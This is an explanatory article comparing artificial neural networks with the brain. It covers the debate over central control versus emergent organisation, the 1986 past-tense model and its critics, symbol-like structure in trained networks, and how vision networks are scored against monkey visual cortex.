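# Artificial neural networks and the brain: how they differ, and whether learned behaviour is centrally controlled or emergent

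## Neurons, artificial units and what "central control" could mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical system of many simple elements joined by connections of different strengths. It learns a task by changing those strengths. The idea came from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as small logical devices, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network that could learn from examples. Interest faded in the 1970s and returned in the 1980s with connectionism, a movement whose members hoped to explain the human mind with such networks. The large language models behind today's chatbots descend from the same work.

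The connectionists took this likeness as a reason to doubt that the mind has a central controller. Many psychologists had pictured the mind as working much like a conventional computer, in which a central processor follows a program step by step, but the brain seemed to contain no such processor. In *The Architecture of Mind*, David Rumelhart, one of the movement's leaders, described systems in which every element does its own small job, and wrote, "There is no executive or other overseer." On this account, most behaviour comes from a large set of components that constrain one another. The claim is harder to test than it looks, partly because "no overseer" can mean several things.

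### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell with a branching set of input fibres, the dendrites, and usually one output fibre, the axon. The axons of other neurons end on it at junctions called synapses. Signals arriving there push the voltage across the cell's membrane up (excitation) or down (inhibition). If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a brief all-or-none electrical pulse that travels down the axon. At the far end the spike can trigger the release of a chemical, which acts on the next cell. Synapses differ in strength, and much of the brain's learning consists of changes in those strengths. Rumelhart gives a figure of up to 100,000 inputs per neuron in some parts of the brain.

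The artificial counterpart is a unit, a simplified version of a neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse, and adds up the products to get its net input. An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's activation, which is the number it passes on.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, 1, 0.5 and 2, with weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse. The net input is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1. A threshold function that outputs 1 for any positive net input and 0 otherwise gives an activation of 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−net)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, gives about 0.73.

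A real neuron does much more than compute a weighted sum. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, regard the weighted sum as a drastic simplification, mainly because dendrites process signals before they reach the cell body.

Some networks bring in chance. In a stochastic unit the net input fixes only the probability that the unit switches on:

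p(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−net/T))

*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) describes a learning network built from such units. T, called the "temperature" after the term in physics, sets how much chance matters. With a net input of 1 and T = 1, the probability that the unit outputs 1 is 0.73, the same number as before. The ordinary logistic unit outputs 0.73 every time, while the stochastic unit outputs 1 about 73% of the time and 0 otherwise. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.88. As T approaches zero, the unit becomes a simple threshold device, and at very high T its output is close to a coin toss whatever its input. In the slides of a Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) says that a unit with a big positive input nearly always turns on.

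A designer can give each concept its own unit, or use a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents each concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can represent ten concepts one at a time under the first scheme, and can form 1,024 different patterns under the second. In a distributed representation, a single unit means little by itself. Damage to one unit tends to blur many concepts slightly instead of erasing one, and someone who inspects units individually may miss organisation that exists only in the pattern.

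### Layers, training and the transformer

In most artificial networks, the units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network an example and measures the difference between the network's output and the desired one as a single number, the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. When the network is in use after training, the weights normally stay fixed and only the activations vary. A brain has no such clean division between training and use, because its synapses keep changing while it works.

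The program adjusts each weight based on how the adjustment would affect the loss. If the logistic unit above should have produced 1 instead of 0.731, its squared error, a common choice of loss, is 0.072. Raising the first weight by 0.1 lifts the output to 0.750 and cuts the loss to 0.062. Raising the third weight by the same amount cuts the loss to 0.054, because that weight multiplies a larger input. Testing every weight this way in a network with a trillion weights would take a trillion trials for a single step. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how fast the loss would change with each weight, all in one pass. It is doubtful that a brain could do anything similar, since its synapses carry signals mainly in one direction.

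Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a more ordinary layer of units. The attention layer has parallel parts, called heads, that move information between token positions, while the other layer works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

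The blocks do not replace the vector as it goes through. They add to it. If x₀ is the original vector and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, then the next layer takes its input from

x₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. Every layer takes input from the stream and adds output to it, but the stream itself does no processing. In large models the stream is a vector with tens of thousands of dimensions, so different pairs of layers can exchange information along different directions without interfering with each other.

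Some newer models don't use a plain sum of layer outputs. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that this sum grows with depth, so each new contribution counts for less relative to the total. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes both the ordinary version and a scheme called Attention Residuals, in which each layer instead takes a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the content. The layers still communicate through shared outputs, but each now receives its own mixture of them.

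### Size, speed and power

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. A later study used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed both sets of data and concluded that they support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. Each neuron forms thousands of synapses, and Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, put the total at more than 100 trillion.

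Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the network's adjustable numbers and mostly weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest model with public weights at that time. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, it has about 36 for each of the model's parameters. This ratio is only a rough comparison, because a parameter is a single number, while a synapse is a living chemical structure with its own state. The model also uses only 104 billion of its parameters, under 4 per cent, for any given token.

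Neurons work on a scale of milliseconds and computer components on a scale of nanoseconds, a difference of about a million times. Rumelhart inferred from the slowness of neurons that the brain must do tasks such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence mostly in parallel, because people do them in about a second, which leaves time for only a hundred or so neural steps in a row. Transformers also combine parallel computation with a limited number of sequential steps, but they do so because their designers wanted computations that chips could run side by side. Kimi K3, for example, passes each token through 93 layers, although the comparison with neural steps is loose because each layer involves several operations in sequence.

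The brain, however, uses less power. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the human brain's use at about 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics* gives a range of 10 to 20. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for some 5,700 years. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because a company trains a model once and then runs copies for many people, and because evolution had already done part of the brain's preparation. Another difference, which is relevant to control, is that brains are full of loops in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, whereas a language model processes each token largely in one direction, from the first layer to the last.

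### Central control and emergence

Central control is a form of organisation in which one part oversees and directs the processing done by the others. Emergence is the appearance, through interaction or learning, of organisation that nobody built into the parts. A system can have both, either or neither, although people often treat them as opposites, because the first term describes how a system is arranged and the second describes how that arrangement came about. The scheduler that decides which program a computer runs next is central control designed by engineers. A flock of starlings has neither a leader nor a designer, so its organisation is emergent but not central. A group of children who start as equals may come to follow one of them, which is central control that emerged. Traffic lights on fixed timers follow an engineer's plan, but no light directs the others, so their organisation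 is neither central nor emergent.

In some language models, concentrated organisation came from learning. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of several older models to work out which heads could pass information to which others, and found that the heads formed communities. One community contained all five heads known to let the model copy from earlier in a text. When a token recurs, these heads supply whatever followed it the first time. Removing that community reduced the model's ability to copy in this way by 94.7 per cent. No engineer assigned the job to those heads. In a model with random weights, the couplings between heads are at chance level, and in the Pythia models, where Wang could follow training, unusually strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps.

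That makes copying concentrated and emergent. It does not make the community a controller, since it may simply do the copying without directing anything else. To keep such possibilities apart, it helps to put four questions to any network, living or artificial:

1. Does all behaviour depend on one part?
2. Does one part choose among behaviours?
3. What sets the direction of learning?
4. Is the organisation built in or learned?

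A system can depend on a part without being controlled by it. Everything a transformer does depends on its residual stream, because its layers have no other way to work together. But the stream is a hub, a shared channel that does no processing itself, so it can hardly control the processing in the layers. A hub might still matter for control if some part of the network determined what entered it, but that would need separate evidence.

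Choosing between behaviours is closer to what most people mean by an executive. The simplest part that does this is a switch, a small part whose alteration changes which behaviour the system produces. Like a railway switch, it needs no information about the options it selects between. A full executive would also take in information about what the other parts were doing and use it to choose between them.

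A system can work without an overseer even if its learning was closely directed, so learning has to be considered separately. Rumelhart's framework has no executive among the units, but several of its learning rules rely on a "teacher" that supplies the target for each unit. Modern training goes further by using one loss for the whole network to compute a correction for every weight. Feng and Du argue that the brain has no central teacher of that sort, though chemicals such as dopamine may broadcast a cruder signal of success or failure.

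The distinction between built in and learned is the least clear-cut of the four. In an artificial network, "built in" covers whatever the engineers specified before training. In a brain, it has to mean what genes and early development lay down before experience, such as the innate detection of threats that Patel and colleagues mention, even though no one designed it. Mixtures of built in and learned are common. The designers of Kimi K3 divided many of its units into 896 groups, called experts, of which the model uses 16 at a time. The selection step is therefore built in, but training determines how the model selects experts.

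### Recording, ablation and stimulation

Researchers have three main ways to answer these questions, and they support different conclusions. A radio makes the differences plain.

Recording means measuring activity while the system works. Researchers record neurons in a brain with electrodes or microscopes, and record an artificial network by saving its activations. Recording can show that a part carries information about a choice, and whether the information appears there before or after it appears elsewhere, but it cannot show that the rest of the system uses that information. For example, a voltmeter on a radio's loudspeaker wire would track the music even though the wire does not select the station.

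Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what fails. The equivalent in a brain is a lesion, which is permanent, or an inactivation, which wears off. If a behaviour fails, it needed that part, at least under the conditions of the test. But cutting the radio's power cord also stops the music, so showing that a part is necessary is only weak evidence that it controls the behaviour. Wang's result has this limit. So does a second finding from the same work, that deleting just two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying ability in six models. Copying depends on those dimensions, but the finding doesn't show what they do. It is sensible to also remove randomly chosen parts of the same size, to check whether any damage on that scale would have the same effect.

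A null result from ablation also doesn't prove that the removed part played no role, since another part may do the same job or take it over. Brains can rewire themselves after damage and recover some of what they lost, so tests soon after a lesion and months later may give different results.

Stimulation means adding activity and watching what changes. Neuroscientists do it with electric current, or with light after making chosen neurons sensitive to it. The equivalent in a language model is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations as the model runs. If the behaviour changes, the stimulated part can cause that change, which recording alone cannot establish. It need not cause the change in normal operation, since the added activity may be far stronger than anything the system produces itself, or may take effect only through another part.

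These methods work better on artificial networks than on brains. Anyone with access to an artificial network can record every activation, run the same input with and without a single change, and then undo the change. In a brain, researchers usually record only a small fraction of the neurons, and no two trials start from exactly the same state. Failing to find a controller among a mouse's recorded neurons is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one in a language model.

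The best evidence that a part chooses among behaviours would combine all three methods. The part's activity should predict the choice before it happens, and stimulating the part should change the choice. Removing it should disrupt the choosing but leave the system able to carry out each behaviour. This last condition distinguishes a part that chooses, like the radio's tuning knob, from one that the whole system needs in order to run, like its power cord.

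## A 1986 network that learned English past tenses without rules

Rumelhart and a fellow psychologist, James McClelland, made the fullest early case against a central controller in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They listed the properties of the brain that had most influenced their models. Most were basic facts about neurons, such as how slow and numerous they are, but one was "Distributed, not central, control". Rumelhart later made the same point more bluntly, writing that there is "no executive or other overseer".

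The book also describes a small network that learned to form English past tenses. The network became the best-known test case for connectionism. It tested whether behaviour that follows a rule has to come from a stored rule, which is a different question from whether the brain has an executive. A system could contain no rules and still have a part that directs the others, or it could apply thousands of rules without any such part.

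### Evidence from brain damage

Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that the brain has anything like a program's main routine, which calls subroutines to do particular jobs. They admitted, though, that their idea of distributed control came only "vaguely" from knowledge of the brain. Their main evidence came from Alexander Luria, a Soviet neuropsychologist who studied patients with brain damage. Luria found that complex abilities such as reading or solving problems involved many regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Damage to any of these regions affected performance, but none was absolutely essential.

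Even the frontal lobes, the usual candidate for a central controller, fitted this pattern. Patients with massive frontal damage generally kept some of the affected ability, and mild damage sometimes caused no detectable symptoms. Damage to the parietal lobes, further back, could disrupt the control of behaviour just as badly. Rumelhart and McClelland allowed exceptions for the brainstem, which controls vital functions and the overall state of the brain, and for certain areas of cortex that are critical for receiving information from particular senses.

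Luria's patients are evidence against a part of the brain that all behaviour depends on, but much weaker evidence against a part that chooses among behaviours. Rumelhart and McClelland credited the frontal lobes with helping people to shift strategies and hold back impulsive responses, which sounds a lot like choosing. Recordings from the frontal cortex of animals now offer more detailed evidence than lesions could.

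Another entry on the list was graceful degradation, meaning that performance gets gradually worse as more neurons die. Rumelhart and McClelland gave Alzheimer's disease as an example. They expected their networks to decline gradually too, which researchers can test by deleting units. In a conventional program, by contrast, one broken instruction can stop every process that uses it. But graceful degradation wouldn't rule out a central controller, because the controller could consist of many neurons that back each other up.

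Rumelhart and McClelland were frank about how far their units differed from neurons:

- Units send each other numbers, whereas neurons send spikes, which may have some computational significance of their own.
- A unit can excite some units and inhibit others, but most neurons in the cortex do only one or the other.
- The units in a model are nearly all alike, while the brain may have hundreds of kinds of neuron.
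- Most of the models leave out the chemicals that spread diffusely through regions of the brain.

The missing chemicals matter most for the argument about control. Rumelhart and McClelland thought such chemicals might adjust a network to perform different tasks in different situations. A chemical that did this would act as a switch, and a model without it could make control look more distributed than it is.

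### How the past-tense model worked

Children learning English tend to go through three stages with the past tense. At first they know only a few common forms, most of them irregular, such as "came" and "went", and they usually get them right. As their vocabulary grows, they start to add "-ed" to verbs that don't take it, producing forms such as "goed", "comed" and even "camed". They can also add it to invented verbs, so a child taught that "rick" describes some action will tend to say "ricked". Eventually the correct irregular forms come back, so accuracy on irregular verbs follows a U-shaped curve. The stages overlap, and a child may use both "came" and "comed" in one conversation.

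Many linguists concluded that the child had discovered a rule, since children probably hadn't learned "goed" by copying adults. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland instead compared the rule to the pattern of a honeycomb, which arises from the forces that balls of wax exert on one another. An observer can describe that pattern with a rule even though the rule isn't stored in the wax.

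Their network received the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. A set of on-or-off units can't by itself represent the order of the sounds in a word, so they adapted a scheme from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren that splits a word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#, where # marks the edge of the word. With 35 distinct sounds there are more than 40,000 possible groups, and a network with an input unit and an output unit for each would have needed about two billion weights.

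To reduce the number of units, Rumelhart and McClelland described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is made at the front or the back of the mouth. Each unit stood for a combination of three features, one from each sound in a group, and they kept 460 of these combinations. The group k-ay-m turns on 16 units. One stands for an interrupted consonant (one that blocks the flow of air through the mouth, such as k or m), then a vowel, then another interrupted consonant. The word "map" turns on the same unit, so what the network learns from one word carries over to others that sound partly like it. To encourage this, the designers also turned on some similar but incorrect units for each group, the same ones every time.

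The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with no units in between. Each input had a weight to each output, making 211,600 weights. The output units were stochastic and followed the same formula as those in a Boltzmann machine, except that each subtracted a threshold from its net input. The temperature was 200 throughout the verb training.

All the weights start at zero, and if the thresholds do too, each output unit has a 50 per cent chance of turning on when the network receives its first verb, for example "come". The program compares the resulting pattern with the correct pattern for "came", one unit at a time. If "come" has turned on 100 input units and an output unit that should be on for "came" has stayed off, the learning rule adds 1 to each of the 100 weights from the active inputs to that unit and subtracts 1 from the unit's threshold. The next time the network receives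 "come", the unit's net input exceeds its threshold by 101, so its chance of turning on is 1/(1 + exp(−101/200)), or 0.62. For a unit that turned on when it should have stayed off, the rule does the opposite, and the chance falls to 0.38. The rule makes no change for a unit that was already right.

The procedure is the same for every verb, regular or irregular. The network has no separate place for "come". Other verbs that share some of its features use some of the same 100 weights into each output unit, so training on those verbs can undo part of what the network has learned about "come".

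### The fall and rise of "came"

Rumelhart and McClelland began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, including "come". After ten passes through these, they added 410 verbs of medium frequency and ran another 190 passes through the whole set. They kept 86 rarer verbs for testing.

For each irregular verb, they compared the strength of several candidate forms, meaning how well each accounted for the network's output. For "come", the candidates were "came", "come", "comed" and "camed". Over the first ten passes, the average strength of the correct forms of the eight irregular verbs rose above 0.5, while that of the forms with a wrongly added "-ed" fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. When they added the new verbs, the correct forms weakened sharply, and from about pass 11 to pass 30 the "-ed" forms were stronger. After that, the correct forms became the stronger ones again and kept improving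 until training ended.

The network's errors also changed in kind. For "come" and several other classes of verb that keep their final sound, forms like "comed" were at first much stronger than forms like "camed", but the "camed" type overtook them at about pass 40. Some data on children show a similar shift. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that the network could change a vowel and add an ending at once because the two changes affect different parts of the word. With "sleep" and "slept" the changes overlap, and double forms such as "slepted" stayed weak.

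The dip in the U-shaped curve began almost entirely because of the training schedule. At pass 11 the learning rule stayed the same, but the number of verbs rose from 10 to 420 and the share of regular verbs rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland showed the effect more clearly in a miniature network with eight inputs and eight outputs. They trained it on one pattern that followed a simple rule and one exception, until each output unit was right close to 90 per cent of the time. Then they switched to a set of 18 patterns, of which only the exception broke the rule. After ten passes, the network was treating the exception as regular. After 40 it still got the crucial units wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right.

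If training had started with the full set, the network would not have got the exception right early on, and accuracy on it would presumably have only risen. The later recovery, by contrast, came from the learning rule working through a fixed set of patterns. The length of the dip was also partly due to the random output units, which Rumelhart and McClelland chose partly because they slow learning and so prolong the influence of regular verbs on irregular ones.

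Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that their training schedule exaggerated the change in a child's experience. But they pointed out that children's vocabularies grow very rapidly at some point, and argued that the change would look abrupt on a scale of years. Their critics replied that the share of regular verbs in children's speech does not jump when the errors begin. Later modellers trained three-layer networks with backpropagation on artificial verbs. They found that a network could start getting individual verbs wrong and then recover without any sudden change in vocabulary, because the different patterns compete for the same weights. So a network can produce small dips in accuracy without such a change, but the large early dip in the 1986 model is poor evidence about children.

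### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They called the model a tour de force and admired its precise predictions, but rejected it as an account of how children learn language.

Some of their objections concern the way the network codes sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words break down into the same set of three-sound groups, so the network could never distinguish them. The code also makes "slit" and "silt" look unrelated, because they share no groups. Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that the code was good enough for the 500 most common English verbs, which is a fair defence of the experiment but not of the code as a theory of how people represent words.

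Homophones cause a different problem. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". The network receives only sounds, so it cannot treat them as two verbs. An obvious fix is to add the verb's meaning to the input. Pinker and Prince argued that if such faults could be fixed at all, the fix would copy something from the symbolic theory, such as a mental dictionary whose entries are distinct from their sounds. But a pattern of units for meaning needn't work like a dictionary entry, so adding one borrows less from the symbolic theory than they suggested.

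The model had mixed results on new verbs. It was tested on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the regular verbs, the correct form was the only strong response. For another 12 it was one of two or more strong responses, and for the remaining 12 it was not a strong response. Some errors were very odd, such as "membled" (alongside "mailed") for "mail" and "squawked" for "squat". Pinker and Prince considered this a failure at the task the designers had set. In their original chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland had already pointed out that children make mistakes too, and in a classic experiment gave the regular form for only 51 per cent of invented verbs. The comparison works for the error rate but not for the kind of error, since Rumelhart and McClelland themselves thought people unlikely to say "membled".

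The objection that a defender of the model would find hardest to dismiss concerns the regular ending. People readily add "-ed" to an invented verb that sounds like nothing in English, such as "ploamph", and find the result as natural as they do with an ordinary-sounding one such as "plip". The 1986 model was much less consistent. Its tendency to add the ending depended on how closely the new verb resembled verbs it had been trained on, as one would expect from a network that generalises only by similarity. This difference suggests that people treat the regular ending as something closer to a rule.

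Later networks have dealt with many of the complaints about performance. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained networks that process a word one sound at a time, so they do not need three-sound groups. These learned almost all the verbs in their training set and formed the right past tense for nearly all the new regular verbs. A year later, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that how closely the networks matched people's choices for invented verbs varied from one training run to the next. Even the combined results of many runs matched people less well than an older rule-based model did. Success at the task is therefore not enough to show that people do it the same way. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear who had won the debate, although the 1986 model's central ideas had spread widely and turned attention to the statistics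 of the language people hear.

### What the model can show about control

In the rule-based account that Pinker and Prince defended, a specific entry (the past tense of "go" is "went") blocks the general rule that would otherwise produce "goed". The 1986 network has no part that makes this kind of choice. It produces "went" because its weights favour that word's features, and it can produce "goed" if the weights change. For this one small decision, the model shows that a system can arrive at an answer without a part that selects it.

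But the network only turns a verb's stem into its past tense. As Pinker and Prince pointed out, it leaves out whatever decides that a sentence needs a past-tense form. A speaker says "I went" but "I didn't go", and makes that choice from the meaning and grammar of the whole sentence, before the step the network models. If the mind had an executive for language, it would more likely be at that earlier stage.

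The training program also directed learning closely, supplying the correct value for each of the 460 output units on every trial. Rumelhart and McClelland assumed that children do something similar when they compare a form they produce internally with one they hear from adults, but this requires a child to have already worked out that "came" goes with "come". The designers also built in the coding of sounds and the procedure that turned output patterns back into words, while the weights between them emerged through learning.

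### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a broader objection, also in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "cats chase dogs" can also understand "dogs chase cats". A system that manipulates symbols should handle both, because the sentences use the same parts and combine them in the same way. But an engineer could train a connectionist network to handle one and not the other, so a network that handled both would seem to do so by luck. If a network did link such abilities systematically, they argued, it would be because it implemented a symbol system, and the symbols would still explain the thinking.

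One reply is that people learn to be systematic, and that a network could too if it were given enough varied examples. This explains how the ability might arise but not what form it takes inside the network. Paul Smolensky, a contributor to the 1986 book, addressed that problem with tensor products, a way to combine a word with its role in a sentence.

If we leave out the verb and represent "cats" as the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) whichever animal does the chasing. The tensor product multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "cats" as subject becomes (1, 0, 2, 0) and "dogs" as object becomes (0, 3, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 3, 2, 1). If the animals swap roles, the total is (3, 1, 1, 2), so the two sentences have different vectors even though they use the same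 words and roles.

This showed that a network could represent structure systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that someone had designed the scheme to imitate symbols, so it supported their view that a successful network would implement a symbol system. In 1988 neither side could settle whether networks would come to use anything like this scheme on their own.

### Symbol-like structure in trained networks

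There is now good evidence that they do. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the internal vectors of ordinary trained networks with ones built from tensor products. They chose the possible roles in advance, fitted the vectors for the words and roles, and checked whether the rest of the network still worked. In ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters, a scheme that labelled each letter by its distance from both ends preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the answers.

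They also tested the idea behind the 1986 sound code by labelling each letter according to its neighbours. In networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters, this always worked less well than labelling each letter by its distance from the two ends of the sequence, even though it allowed 729 possible labels and the other scheme only 21. Pinker and Prince's doubts about the code seem justified, at least for these tasks, since networks that learned their own representation of order learned a different one.

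McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced its vectors for the changing parts of the input at every layer. With the best set of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They also edited the structure. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as a description of the object and added those for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then tended to respond as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, it behaved as predicted 90.3 per cent of the time on average, which shows that the model uses this structure.

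In most cases the fitted vectors also worked for combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out of the fitting, so the networks were not just storing each combination separately. That looks like the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but the networks' behaviour often falls short of it. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic representations only for the combinations it covers. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that nothing about a network guarantees systematicity, although training can produce it without a designer building it in.

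This may count against some parts of the 1986 view, but it supports the idea that rule-like behaviour can come from simple units that start with no rules. GPT-OSS learned subjects and objects without anyone building them in. This doesn't show that children learn them the same way, because language models train on far more language than any child hears, and their training text comes from people who may already think in symbols.

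It counts against the stronger claim that a rule is nothing "more than a description of the language", as Rumelhart and McClelland put it. If changing a word's role inside a model changes the answer as a grammar would predict, then the role is part of how the model works. The past-tense network, however, had no units between input and output in which such rules could form, and its errors on unfamiliar verbs suggest that it lacked them.

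McCoy and colleagues take a position between the two camps, arguing that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. One of their results fits this view. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. It reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences perfectly from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, and 96 per cent from the tensor-product versions. The original vectors apparently contained the symbolic structure in a noisy form, which the fitted versions cleaned up.

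These results leave the 1986 view of control largely intact. A model can have structured representations without one part directing the rest, and nothing in the experiments points to such a part. The structure is spread across the model. Each edit changed numbers throughout a vector, and edits to a word's role worked much less well when the researchers confined them to that word's own position in the text.

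## Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have found some of the closest matches between networks and brains in vision. When a network learns to name the objects in photographs, its activations come to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to the same photographs, even though nobody trained it to match those responses.

The ventral visual stream is a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. In the first area, V1, many neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Some neurons in IT respond mainly to one kind of object, such as faces or chairs, and keep responding when the object moves or turns.

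The networks are mostly convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs over a wider area. This layered design came partly from biology, so some of the networks' likeness to the visual cortex was there before any training. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that "complex" cells in V1 combine the outputs of simpler ones.

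### How researchers score a match

Researchers show the same images to the network and the animal. Units and neurons don't pair off one to one, so the usual method is to fit a linear map. For each recorded neuron, a regression finds the weights that bring

predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

as close as possible to the neuron's real responses, where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the units in one layer. The researchers then fix these weights and predict the neuron's responses to new images. Without new images the score would mean little, because a regression with a thousand or more units to draw on can fit almost anything it has already processed.

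Even a perfect model would miss some of the variation in a neuron's responses, because the neuron responds differently each time an animal looks at the same picture. The noise ceiling is the best score that this variability allows. If differences between images and random variation contribute equally to the variance of a neuron's responses, no model can explain more than 50 per cent of the variance in single responses. Averaging the responses to four showings of each image cuts the random variance to a quarter, which raises the ceiling to 80 per cent. A model that explains 40 per cent of the variance in those averages has therefore explained half of the variance that any model could explain.

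Another method, representational similarity analysis, measures how different the responses to each pair of images are in the network and in the brain, then compares the two sets of differences. It does not require a map between units and neurons. If images of a cat and a dog produce similar patterns in both systems, and an image of a car produces a very different one in both, the systems match on those three images.

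### The 2014 result

The founding study was *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), by Yamins, Hong and colleagues. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects such as boats, faces and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared against random backgrounds that did not help identify them.

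In an initial test of thousands of small networks with one to three layers, different designs and random weights, those whose outputs were more useful for recognising objects also tended to better predict neural responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those that a search had selected for recognition.

Yamins and colleagues then used a similar search to build a four-layer network that was much better at recognition. They chose its design using a separate set of images that showed different objects, and used the neural data only to fit the final linear map. At the typical IT site, the network's top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The network also predicted IT better than a hypothetical model given the correct category of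 every object, so it had captured more about IT than object categories.

The order of the layers matched the order of the areas. Each successive layer predicted IT better than the last, while V4, which comes before IT, matched the third layer best, at 51.7 per cent. Later experiments suggest that this order depends partly on learning. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 matched a later network layer than V1 did for most training tasks. But the two areas matched the same layer for a few tasks, such as solving jigsaws, and in an untrained network of the same design.

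Newer networks do better still, though how much better depends on the standard. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that researchers should also measure how well one animal's brain predicts another's. If one monkey's brain predicts 60 per cent of the explainable variance in another's, it makes little sense to fault a network for reaching only 54. On a common set of IT recordings, networks reach about 90 per cent of the monkey-to-monkey score. The paper's proposed test requires that a model differ from brains no more than brains differ from one another, and that its behaviour match too.

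### Very different networks get similar scores

These scores do not favour one kind of network, which makes them less informative. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models with scans of human brains. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors were the same, and so did networks trained for very different purposes. The models' own representations clearly varied, so Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual methods of linking models to brains are too flexible.

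Language models add to that suspicion. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues point out in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that even models trained only on text can predict the brain's responses to images. A model that cannot take in a picture presumably doesn't work like a visual cortex, though both may carry information about what the picture shows.

The score is also weak evidence of how a network learned. In *Local learning is all you need* (2026), networks that adjusted their weights using only local information matched the human visual cortex at least as well as established networks, but versions of the same design trained with backpropagation also matched it well. However, two variants that explicitly subtracted the network's expectations from its input scored lower overall, especially in higher visual areas.

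### Images that only a network recognises

Better evidence that networks and people differ comes from metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. Colour screens use them to show yellow. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light because both excite the eye's colour receptors in the same way.

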